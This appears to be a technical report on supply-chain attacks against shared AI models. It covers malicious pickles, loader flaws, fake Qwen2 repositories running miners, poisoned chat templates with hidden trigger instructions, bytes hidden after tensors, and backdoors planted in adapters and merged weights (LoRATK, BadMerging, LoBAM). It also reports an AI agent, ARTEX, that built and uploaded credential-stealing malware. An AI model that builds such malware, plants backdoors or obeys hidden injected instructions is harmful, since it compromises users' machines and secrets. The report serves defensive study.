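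The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had the kernels package, which can fetch kernels (small, fast routines for a graphics processor) from the hub. Transformers let a value from the stranger's configuration file reach the code that loads them. Pluto reported this in February, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. Transformers now blocks such values and requires the user's consent before it loads untrusted external kernels.

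Pluto estimates that the affected versions were downloaded 232 million times. The number of exposed machines must be far smaller, since automated systems download the same library repeatedly and the flaw needed the extra package. Following the official advice did not protect those machines. Using safetensors or weights_only would not have helped either, because the harmful value was in the configuration file.

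In July, *FaceHugger*, by Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran, described similar flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, which has about 200,000 installs a day. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains their common cause: the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, after a separate request to the hub. Anyone who could make the loader find code that the check had not seen could bypass the setting.

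Zafran's findings received three CVE numbers:

- CVE-2026-44827 came from the way the library built a file name when the user had not asked for any custom code. The loader would run a file with that name if the repository contained one, but the check did not look for it.
- CVE-2026-45804 was a matter of timing. A publisher could change the configuration after the check and before the load, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests. The user also had to be downloading the model for the first time. In a busy repository, an attacker who briefly changed the file and then restored it could expect to catch somebody.
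- CVE-2026-44513 covered three further variants. In one of them, loading a model from a copy on the user's own disk bypassed the check entirely.

Pinning a commit should close the 0.3-second gap, because a commit's contents can't change between two requests. It would not have protected against the file-name flaw, since the pinned version would contain the same unexamined file every time.

Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, on 1 May. It moved the check to the step that loads the code, which seems the right fix because any code the loader runs must now pass the check first. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers and says Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

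All of these were vulnerabilities in the libraries that a malicious repository would still have had to exploit. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Mascellino reports that one did. In the known attacks, users opened an unsafe file or turned on the setting themselves.

### Scanning on the hub

Hugging Face scans files when somebody uploads them. Siddiq and colleagues list ClamAV, which looks for known malware, Picklescan, which checks pickles, and TruffleHog, which finds passwords and keys that publishers left in by accident. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also contribute scanners. As of October 2025, the other four platforms documented no automatic malware scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution instead, which is practical for 16 repositories but not for a hub that gains about 2,200 repositories a day. No platform isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine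 while a model loaded.

Picklescan marks a pickle as unsafe if it finds a function on its list of dangerous ones, while the weights_only option accepts only functions on a list of allowed ones. If a harmless function is missing from the allowed list, users notice because a good file fails to load, whereas a dangerous function missing from Picklescan's list lets a bad file pass without anyone noticing. Python and its libraries contain many thousands of functions, so a complete list of dangerous ones is probably impossible to compile.

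### Malicious pickles, 2024 to early 2026

In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% were built with PyTorch, and about 20% opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker give commands.

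One of them, a pickle in the repository baller423/goober2, connected to an address on a South Korean research network. A close copy appeared under another account, with a warning on its model card not to download it. JFrog let the code connect from a decoy computer containing false secrets, but no commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible and wrote that most of the "malicious" code on the hub came from people testing what was possible, for instance by opening the calculator. The figure of 100 is therefore a poor estimate of the number of criminal attacks. Experiments can still do damage. Hugging Face blocked another model from the second account after users filed several reports of a dangerous payload, which JFrog took to mean that the model had harmed them.

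Hugging Face marked dangerous pickles as unsafe but let people download them. Its scanner also missed a Python module that JFrog's team used to run code from a test model they had uploaded, and the model's page showed no warning.

A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not marked as unsafe, and named the evasion technique nullifAI. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* gives two likely reasons the scanners missed them. The files were not compressed in the usual way for PyTorch models, which was probably enough to get them past Picklescan, and the pickles inside were broken partway through.

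The break worked because Picklescan and Python read the same file differently. Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so it ran the harmful code before reaching the damaged part. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* adds that Picklescan displayed an error but didn't report the dangerous functions. A safer scanner would treat any pickle it can't fully read as suspect.

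ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*, and improved Picklescan's handling of broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an attack in progress. Criminals also use pickles. Rapid7 found model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, which give an outsider control of a computer.

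Scanners also raise false alarms. JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of the labels to be false. Many alarms came from `getattr`, a common Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous command, but ordinary vision models also use it to find their own methods. About 28,000 more models carried the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month.

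JFrog published these figures in March 2025 to announce its own scanner on the hub, so it had a reason to make existing scanners look bad, but its examples are still useful. One model that the existing scanners passed contained no harmful code of its own but downloaded a malicious model while loading. A scanner that checks each repository separately would miss this unless it could determine what the download was for.

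The additional scanners did not solve the problem. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, a report from March 2026, describes a pickle disguised as one of Alibaba's Qwen2 language models. It had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner either found no issue or had not yet finished. The file was only 10.2 KB, while even a very small language model with 100 million weights takes about 200 MB at two bytes per weight, so checking the file size would have shown that it was not a real model.

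### The fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026

Attackers can avoid pickle scanners by putting their code in a Python file. Siddiq and colleagues inadvertently tested this gap when they ran ClamAV, Picklescan and two similar tools on their collection. None of the tools reported anything in the code that runs at loading. But these tools mainly inspect saved model files and don't analyse the program code beside them, so the lack of findings isn't evidence that the code was harmless.

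A campaign that began in September 2026 used the gap on a much larger scale. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Pluto Security's investigation, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The repositories were disguised as small Qwen2 models for testing and aimed at people who run models on GPU servers through the programs Xinference and GPUStack.

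The malicious Python ran before the model loaded if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, so the attack needed no flaw in any library. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also removed miners that other intruders had left. Some versions opened a reverse shell too, so deleting the miner might not have removed the intruder's access.

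Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version contained a script that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run such programs, and take over the host machine. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

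The main repository alone had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Pluto warns that not every download is an infection, and the attacker's income supports this, since the main wallet had received only about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, once began mining together and stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The comments in the code were in Chinese and the servers were in Alibaba's cloud, so Pluto thinks the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money, but it has not identified anyone.

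Hugging Face's automatic scans did not detect the campaign. Antipov explains that the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not identify what the Python code would do. Signatures are patterns taken from malware that analysts have already seen, so a new script that downloads and starts a program does not have one yet. Each of the script's steps also occurs in legitimate software. Ordinary developers wrote most of the thousands of unpinned downloads that Bandit found on Hugging Face, so a scanner that treated every download as an attack would make real attacks hard to find among the false alarms.

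A narrower rule might do better. Bandit's most frequent high-severity warning on Hugging Face appeared only 56 times in code from 36,697 repositories. On OpenCSG, the most frequent one, for starting another program through the system's command line, appeared 35 times. At those rates, a hub could have a person read every file that triggers such a warning. Attackers would learn to write scripts that avoid the warnings, but doing so would take some effort.

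### A credential stealer made by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 a new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. Its files contained no weights, but did contain a program that steals passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how JFrog traced the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine it came from and posted that machine's secrets to the hub, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these JFrog concluded, with high confidence, that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

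The model had three ways to run its code. It contained malicious pickles, which PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block unless the user turns off weights_only. It also had a malicious chat template, which Transformers blocks. Finally, its configuration file pointed to Python classes that would run for anyone who had turned on trust_remote_code.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. About five hours after the first model, it published mistral-7b-utterance under a new account name. This version had no weights, so Hugging Face had no pickle to scan and showed no warning. It searched for the folders and database settings of what seems to have been one particular model-serving system.

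The program used the attacker's access key to upload what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face. A company that blocks connections to unknown addresses would probably have allowed this upload, because its servers need the hub to download models. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and the only secrets JFrog found in them were the agent's own.

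## Chat templates and hidden bytes in model files

Heron-GGUF contains no pickle and no Python classes, so most attacks that run code when a model loads won't work through it. Its chat template can still do harm. As NobodyWho explains in *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, these templates are written in Jinja2, a programming language with loops and conditions, and the one that ships with Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long.

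Suppose the practice in Utrecht asks for a letter about knee pain. The chat program holds a list of messages, each labelled with a role. A system message contains standing instructions from whoever set up the program, such as "write formal Dutch", and a user message contains the request. The template joins these messages into one text, with a marker before each to show its role. The model receives this text without a record of which parts a person typed and which the template supplied.

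The account that converted Heron-GGUF could add a few lines to the template that insert another system message when the latest request mentions knee pain, telling the model to recommend one brand of painkiller. Developers train chat models to treat system messages as authoritative, so the model would probably comply, and the user would see only the request and the finished letter in the chat window. Merging and rounding might weaken a backdoor in Heron-Dutch, but they don't affect the template, which adds its text every time the model runs.

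This attack needs no software flaw, because a poisoned template only compares and adds text, which every template must be able to do. An attack that Patrick Peng demonstrated in 2024 relied on a flaw in the popular library llama-cpp-python, which ran templates without restrictions and so let them run commands on the computer that loaded them. The library's developers fixed that flaw. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), written for the company Pillar Security, gave the first public description of the poisoned-template method.

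### Tests on 18 models

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, February 2026) measures the effect on 18 models from seven families. An expanded version, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), adds tests on software agents.

Write m for the conversation, T for the clean template, t for the trigger phrase and p for the hidden instruction. The poisoned template T′ then works as follows:

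T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains t

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

When the trigger is absent, the model receives the same text as it would from the clean template, so tests on such inputs cannot detect the backdoor. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, this one can be found by reading the template, which contains both the condition and the instruction.

A good trigger is a phrase that intended victims often type and other people rarely do. Fogel and colleagues used "please answer precisely" for factual questions and "include references if relevant" for research questions. The victim types the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to be present.

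They tested every combination of clean or poisoned template, with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions each. The hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger. It barely moved when they added only the trigger or only the poisoned template, and it fell to 14.8% with both. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Clean template, no trigger | Poisoned template, trigger |
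|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are generally easier to attack this way, though they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other. Qwen3-4B looks like an exception because it resists giving wrong answers, but that resistance evidently doesn't extend to hidden instructions in general. It included the attacker's web address every time the hidden instruction called for it.

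Across all 18 models, the attack success rate for web addresses averaged about 90% when the address was visible, 81% when the model had to put it in a hidden comment, and 67% when it had to encode it. None of the models produced the address without both the trigger and the poisoned template.

The tests were repeated with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, which are inference engines (programs that load and run a model). Triggered accuracy stayed below 10% on all four. This is expected because each engine runs the template before the model receives any input.

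In tests on agents, which can act as well as write, the hidden instruction was to carry out the attacker's task. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B, compared with less than 1% without the trigger. A defence that marks off e-mails and web pages so that the model doesn't treat them as instructions made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction was not in that material. On a second benchmark, a stricter defence cut the rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

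### Why the hub's scanners passed the templates

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Their published screenshot of one, based on Microsoft's Phi-4, shows a completed security scan and no warning. A template with an extra condition is ordinary text and matches nothing the hub's scanners check for.

A user who checked the template could also have read the wrong one. A GGUF repository often offers the same model at several levels of rounding, each in its own file with its own template. Fogel found that Hugging Face's page displayed only the template from the first file, so an attacker could put a clean template there and poison the rest. Pillar Security reported this in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, a program for running models at home, answered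 that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Hugging Face is partly right, because the poisoned templates do nothing that a template isn't allowed to do, but showing one file's template as though it applied to all of them is harder to defend.

Templates are easy to inspect. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a file's template with the original publisher's, line by line. It raises false alarms because many people change templates for good reasons. The researchers also suggest scanning for suspicious combinations, such as a check on the user's words followed by a new system message, but concede that an attacker could disguise these.

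A list of approved templates may work better. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on the hub but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to read. A disguised template would not be on the list, so the hub could hold it for review without first analyzing what it does.

Users can also avoid the problem by supplying their own template. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) notes that llama.cpp and Ollama accept one in place of the template in the file. The practice could use the laboratory's template from Heron-Base if the later fine-tunes still expect that format.

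### Bytes after the last tensor

A GGUF file can also carry a complete program that has nothing to do with the model. The file starts with a header and settings, followed by a table listing each tensor's position and size, then the weights. Software such as llama.cpp reads the parts that the table points to and ignores everything else.

Suppose the weights in Heron-GGUF start at byte 10,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later. The file should be 5,010,000,000 bytes long, apart from a little padding. If it is 5,021,470,000 bytes, about 11.5 MB aren't part of any tensor. The model still loads and answers as usual, without warning the user.

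The safetensors loader makes this comparison and rejects a file with bytes left over. GGUF readers don't, although the table contains all the information they need. Their developers could add the check without changing the format.

Rejecting leftover bytes removes only the easiest hiding place. Düzgün describes a 2021 project, EvilModel, that hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, where changes hardly affect its answers. In the lab, Düzgün also hid data in quantized weights, using blocks whose scale is zero. The software reads every weight in such a block as zero, whatever integers the file contains. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so the stricter loader doesn't stop poisoned templates.

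Hidden bytes do nothing by themselves because no loader runs them. An attacker still has to get a person or other software to extract the hidden program from the file and start it.

### Five models in November 2026

Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389 public repositories. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests.

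| Account | Models | Downloads | Effect of the template | Program after the last tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Every reply began with a command for the user to run | Windows trojan |
| timdedid | 3 identical copies | 482 | "What is" in a message triggered an order to agents to download and run a script | None |

Mir2k opened its account on 22 November and uploaded the two models that day and on 24 November. The trojan was already in both files, but their templates were clean. On 26 November the account replaced the templates twice. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the replacements about nine hours apart. From then on, the models began each reply with a command that would extract and start the trojan, which steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency. Düzgün found no earlier public report of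 anyone combining a program at the end of a model file with a malicious template added days later.

Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged the live files. In one file, the attacker added half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which would defeat a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes. In the other, compression removed the patterns that scanners look for.

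timdedid chose a far more common trigger than Fogel and colleagues did. Almost anyone who tries out a chat model will soon type "What is", so the trigger reaches many users but is also easy to stumble on in a test. It could do serious damage only where an agent had permission to run commands and the model obeyed. Düzgün couldn't retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Düzgün's headline puts the number of victims at more than 2,400, but nobody knows how many computers were infected. Loading either account's models did no harm by itself, and copies of Mir2k's models from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the command. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days. Faisal reports that they had been downloaded 2,807 times by then. On 29 November, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Ollama's public library still offered a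 copy of timdedid's model. KIberblick identified the copy by its SHA-256 digest, without downloading it.

### A verdict on one revision

On Monday 23 November, the chat template in Mir2k's first model was clean. By the evening of Thursday 26 November, the same address served a file with a poisoned template. A program that requests a model by name alone normally gets the latest revision, so a team that had approved the repository on Monday would have received the poisoned file without another check.

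A scan result therefore applies to only one revision. A useful record identifies that revision by its commit identifier or digest and lists what the scan looked for. The person who read the file on Monday checked only the template. The trojan was already at the end of the file, and comparing the file's length with its tensor table would have exposed it three days before the command appeared.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page states that the company scans every file and starts a scan at each commit, which is the right time. However, KIberblick reads the documentation as limiting malware scans to files under 2 GB, which would exclude most GGUF models with more than a few billion weights. A new scan of Mir2k's files would have helped only if it had examined the template.

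Pinning Monday's commit would have kept the command out, but the trojan would have stayed on the disk. The file's digest changes when somebody tampers with the template, but also when the publisher fixes a typo. To tell which happened, a user has to extract the old and new templates and compare them.

### How common such files are

Only 226,310 of the 3,273,389 repositories contained GGUF files, so the relevant rate for the five malicious GGUF models is about 22 per million, or one in 45,000, rather than 1.5 per million. The rate may be much higher among uncensored models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 with such labels in July, which would make the rate roughly one in 1,300. That figure is shaky because it combines counts from different months and uses a group chosen after the malicious files had been located.

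These rates cover only what the scan could detect. According to Local Model Watch, the scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them and read only the beginning and end of each GGUF file, and Düzgün then removed security tests and research samples by hand. The scan could find suspicious templates and programs placed after the last tensor, but not data hidden among the weights, which it did not read, or a backdoor trained into them. It might also have missed a well-disguised template. Five is therefore best read as a minimum for two kinds of attack on one day.

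A single day's count is also a poor measure of how many malicious models appear over a year. If about five such repositories were always online, and each typically stayed up for a week, the hub would receive around 260 a year. Nobody has published scans frequent enough to test either assumption.

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, an earlier survey for the software company Splunk, found no malicious templates in about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". Attackers may have started using it during the year, but the difference could also be chance, because November's five models came from only two accounts. At the same rate of malicious accounts per repository, January's smaller collection would have contained 1.4 such accounts on average. If such accounts appear independently, the chance of finding none was about one in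 four.

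## Backdoors in adapters and merged weights

A model can pass every check described so far and still contain a backdoor. Suppose the practice in Utrecht confirms that Heron-GGUF has the laboratory's own chat template and no bytes after the last tensor. The hobbyist could still have hidden the painkiller backdoor, with a village's name as its trigger, in the weights of Heron-Dutch. The backdoor would consist of small changes to numbers that the model needs anyway, so no line in the file would reveal it.

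### How weights can hold a trigger

The smallest possible adapter shows how numbers alone can do this. At rank 1, the matrix B is a single column b, and A is a single row a. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by its weight matrix W. With the adapter added, and its scaling constant set to 1, the result is

W′x = Wx + b(a·x)

The product a·x is the sum of the products of the matching entries of a and x. Suppose x has three entries, and the third is 1 if the text mentions the village and 0 otherwise. If a is (0, 0, 1), then a·x is 0 for any text that doesn't mention the village, and the adapter changes nothing. When the text does mention it, a·x is 1 and the layer adds b to its output.

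The attacker chooses b for its effect on the text. A language model scores every possible next word. Suppose that "paracetamol" normally scores 5 and the brand name 2, and that the program writes the word with the higher score. If b adds 7 to the brand name's score, the brand name scores 9 and the program writes it instead of "paracetamol", but only in letters that mention the village.

In a real model, thousands of numbers represent a concept such as a village, and training spreads the backdoor's trigger condition over many matrices, so nobody can find it by reading the weights. File scanners can't find it either, because a backdoored weight file contains only valid tensors of the right shapes. A benign fine-tune changes the same weights by similar amounts, so the changes don't reveal the backdoor. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, point out that a model can be safe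 to load but malicious to run, and that scanners address only loading. Finding the backdoor requires studying what the model does, which is hard without knowing the trigger.

### Deliberate backdoors, poisoned data and lost refusals

The hobbyist may be innocent, because a stranger could have planted the painkiller examples in the training data. This attack, called data poisoning, produces the same backdoor. Training on Dutch text could also have weakened the laboratory's safety training, which taught Heron-Base to refuse harmful requests. In that case nobody intended harm, and the model misbehaves without a trigger.

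*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes backdoors, which depend on a trigger in the input, from "safety alignment drift", which affects a broad range of inputs. Somebody who tests a model with a few dozen harmful requests will therefore notice missing refusals, but probably not a backdoor.

Li and colleagues also reran published attacks on small models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In one test they fine-tuned three models on 52,000 instructions, 1% of which were poisoned to teach the models to insert a harmless line of code when a request mentioned Python. The line appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of answers to such requests, and in no more than 1.5% of the others. A second set of poisoned examples, meant to make the models hostile towards Joe Biden, also created a trigger, but it had the opposite effect. About 70%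 of the answers about him became favourable and none became negative.

Poisoning can also produce obvious malicious behaviour. In another test, researchers trained five models to run a malicious download when the user's request ended in a certain phrase. When half of the training examples were poisoned, all five models ran the download every time the phrase appeared, but four of them also ran it in 70% to 100% of ordinary requests. When the researchers lowered the poisoned share to about 17%, the smallest model ran the download in 90% of requests with the phrase and in none without it, while one of the larger models did not learn the backdoor at all. An attacker therefore has to adjust the poisoned share for each model.

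The effect of fine-tuning on refusals is less predictable than people sometimes suggest. Li and colleagues trained adapters on 5,000 general instructions and tested the models with harmful requests. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate went from 100% to 99%, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 82% to 95%. In a separate experiment, they overtrained the same two models on ten harmless questions and answers, on subjects such as building a birdhouse. Refusals fell from 100% to 22% for Qwen and from 74% to 6% for Llama, even though a filter for harmful training data would have found nothing to remove. The procedure was designed to have this effect, so the results can't be used to estimate how often honest publishers cause it by accident.

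### One backdoor for many adapters

An attacker who wants people to download a backdoored adapter has to make it useful, and people want adapters for thousands of different tasks. LoRATK, an attack by Liu and colleagues, avoids training a new backdoor for each task.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Backdoors in adapters tend to depend on the feed-forward matrices. In 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a maths adapter for Llama-2-7B to mention Amazon in answers about OpenAI, which it did 92.5% of the time. After they deleted the adapter's feed-forward matrices, the rate fell to 35% and the maths score did not change. In a 2025 test of a different backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the feed-forward matrices cut the success rate from 100% to 0%,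 while deleting any one kind of attention matrix made no difference.

LoRATK's backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward parts of the model. The attacker trains it once and adds it, without further training, to useful adapters that other people have published. Many of those change only the attention parts. Of the 1,909 adapters that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama-2-7B, 1,299 changed just two kinds of attention matrix. When a useful adapter changes only attention parts, it and the backdoor change different matrices and hardly interfere with each other.

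The table gives average results for this method. Each backdoor success rate is averaged over several kinds of useful adapter and three aims: making the model answer harmful requests, insult the user, or refuse to help.

| Base model | Task | Score with useful adapter alone | Score with backdoor added | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Common sense (eight tests) | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8% |
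| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Common sense (eight tests) | 86.2 | 84.4 | 83.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Medical questions | 60.0 | 53.3 | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Programming | 34.3 | 19.7 | 98.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B scores only 70.4 on the common-sense tests without an adapter, so a user who installs the backdoored one gets a real improvement and has little reason to be suspicious. The backdoor is much easier to notice on the programming tests, for anyone who compares the adapter with the original, because it lowered the Llama adapter's score by a fifth and the Mistral adapter's by more than two fifths.

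LoRATK saves the attacker training effort, but it is not an especially strong attack. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama adapter from scratch on a mixture of common-sense and backdoor examples, it had a task score of 87.4 and a backdoor success rate of 99.7%, both better than LoRATK's. But an attacker would have to repeat that training for every task. Training someone else's finished adapter further on backdoor examples did not solve this problem, because it reduced the average task score to 41.3.

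A hub could look for the unusual combination of matrices that this method changes. Liu and colleagues found that typically fewer than ten honest adapters for a base model changed the same two attention matrices and the feed-forward parts but nothing else. They then built a variant that fills in the missing matrices to match one of the most common combinations, so this check would miss it. The variant performed about as well, with a common-sense score of 84.7 and 95.8% backdoor success on Llama.

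Li and colleagues repeated the basic attack in May 2026 on newer, smaller models, using 99 harmful requests. Qwen3-4B refused 98% to 99% of them before the merge and 9% to 10% afterwards, while its accuracy on a reading test fell by only about one percentage point. For Llama-3.2-3B they report a success rate of 95% to 96%, but this means very little because the model refused at most 2% of the requests before anyone added the backdoor. The survey doesn't give the merged Qwen model's refusal rate for the same requests without a trigger, so some of its drop in refusals could be a general loss of refusals rather than an effect of the backdoor.

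### Image generators and agents

People also share adapters for image generators, often to add a style or a character. MasqLoRA, a 2026 attack, hides a backdoor in such an adapter and reached a success rate of 99.8%. The rate may be high partly because the adapter only has to link a trigger in the prompt to one kind of picture, while an attacker targeting a text model has to deal with the many ways a sentence can continue.

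A more worrying case involves software agents. Haryati and Zychlinski at JFrog trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B that leaks a secret from the agent's working environment as soon as the model has a tool for running commands, without a user having to type a particular word. The model behaves normally in an ordinary chat window, so a person who tries it there before connecting it to tools would see nothing wrong. When the researchers added system messages forbidding the behaviour, the model still leaked the secret in all 20 trials.

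### Why merging weakens an ordinary backdoor

Merging gives some accidental protection. To see how much, it helps to separate the backdoor from the rest of a fine-tune. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) does this by subtraction. Train one copy of the base model on clean data and another on the same data with the backdoor included. The backdoor vector is the difference between their weights:

β = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

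The attacker's task vector is then τ_clean + β, where τ_clean is what an honest fine-tune would have contributed. A merge multiplies the whole task vector by its coefficient λ:

θ = θ_base + λτ_clean + λβ + the other models' scaled task vectors

With task arithmetic's usual coefficient of 0.3, only 30% of the backdoor vector reaches the merged model, and usually almost none of the attacks still work. In the painkiller example, the backdoor raised the brand's score by 7. After the merge, it raises the score by only 2.1, from 2 to 4.1, and "paracetamol" still wins with 5. With the coefficient of 0.5 that the hobbyist used for Heron-Merge, the brand would reach 5.5 and win every time. The score in a real model doesn't change in exact proportion to the weights, but a backdoor can still stop working well before its share of the weights reaches zero.

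In the BadMerging experiments, Zhang and colleagues put a standard backdoor called BadNets into an image classifier, where it worked on every triggered image. When they merged the classifier with five clean ones at a coefficient of 0.3, the success rate fell to 5%. With a different training set, it fell to 1%. Of the four older attacks they tried, the one most resistant to merging kept a success rate of 21% to 25%.

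The clean models in a merge do little to cancel out a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between the task vectors of different tasks, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Vectors this close to right angles barely cancel or reinforce one another, so any weakening of the backdoor comes mainly from the coefficient that multiplies each vector in the merge. In a simple average of ten models, each backdoor vector shrinks to 10% of its original size. Under task arithmetic it stays at 30%, however many clean models the merge includes.

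*Backdoor Vectors* shows that subtracting the backdoor vector β from a backdoored model weakens the attack. However, a defender rarely has the matching clean model needed to calculate β, while an attacker can train one. Combining several backdoor vectors produced a stronger attack that was more likely to survive merging. *Backdoor Vectors* attributes the underlying weakness to the shared base model, which an attacker can download and use to test the attack beforehand.

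### Attacks designed to survive a merge

The attacker can't choose the coefficient and usually doesn't know it. BadMerging therefore makes the backdoor work at both extremes. With a coefficient of 0, the attacker's model contributes nothing, so Zhang and colleagues first design a small visual patch that misleads the unmodified base model to some extent. They then train their own classifier to respond to the same patch, which covers a coefficient of 1. During training, they also blend the image features from both models to cover the values in between.

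At a coefficient of 0.3, the merged classifier mislabelled 98.1% of the triggered images, although the patch covered only 1% of each image. Its average accuracy on clean images was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a merge without a malicious model. Both parts of the method were necessary, since the patch alone succeeded 18% of the time and the special training with an ordinary patch succeeded 22% of the time. The attack remained effective in larger merges, with a success rate of 100% for two models and 92.5% for eight.

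An attacker can contribute a classifier for one task and use it to attack a different task in the merged model. In one test, Zhang and colleagues contributed a model that recognises everyday objects and made the merged model label photographs of other cars as an Acura RL, with 96.3% success. They needed five pictures of the Acura but did not need access to the car classifier.

#### Small updates, amplified

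BadMerging assumes that the attacker has the resources to fine-tune all of a model's weights. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried the attack on a larger image model using only a rank-8 LoRA, and the success rate after merging dropped from 98.6% to 57.3%. They suspect that LoRA changes the weights too little. Measured across all weights, the malicious model's distance from the base was 129 with full fine-tuning but only 5.3 with the adapter.

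Yin and colleagues' remedy is to train a malicious and a clean model, multiply the difference between them (the backdoor vector), and add the result back to the clean model. In the painkiller example, doubling the backdoor vector would turn the increase of 7 into 14. A merge at 0.3 would leave 4.2 of it, enough for the brand to win by 6.2 to 5. With this change, LoBAM's success rate rose to 99.4% in the same test. Multiplying all the malicious model's weights instead reduced the success rate to below 1% for any factor above 2. The researchers think this fails because it enlarges everything in the model, not only the part that serves the attack.

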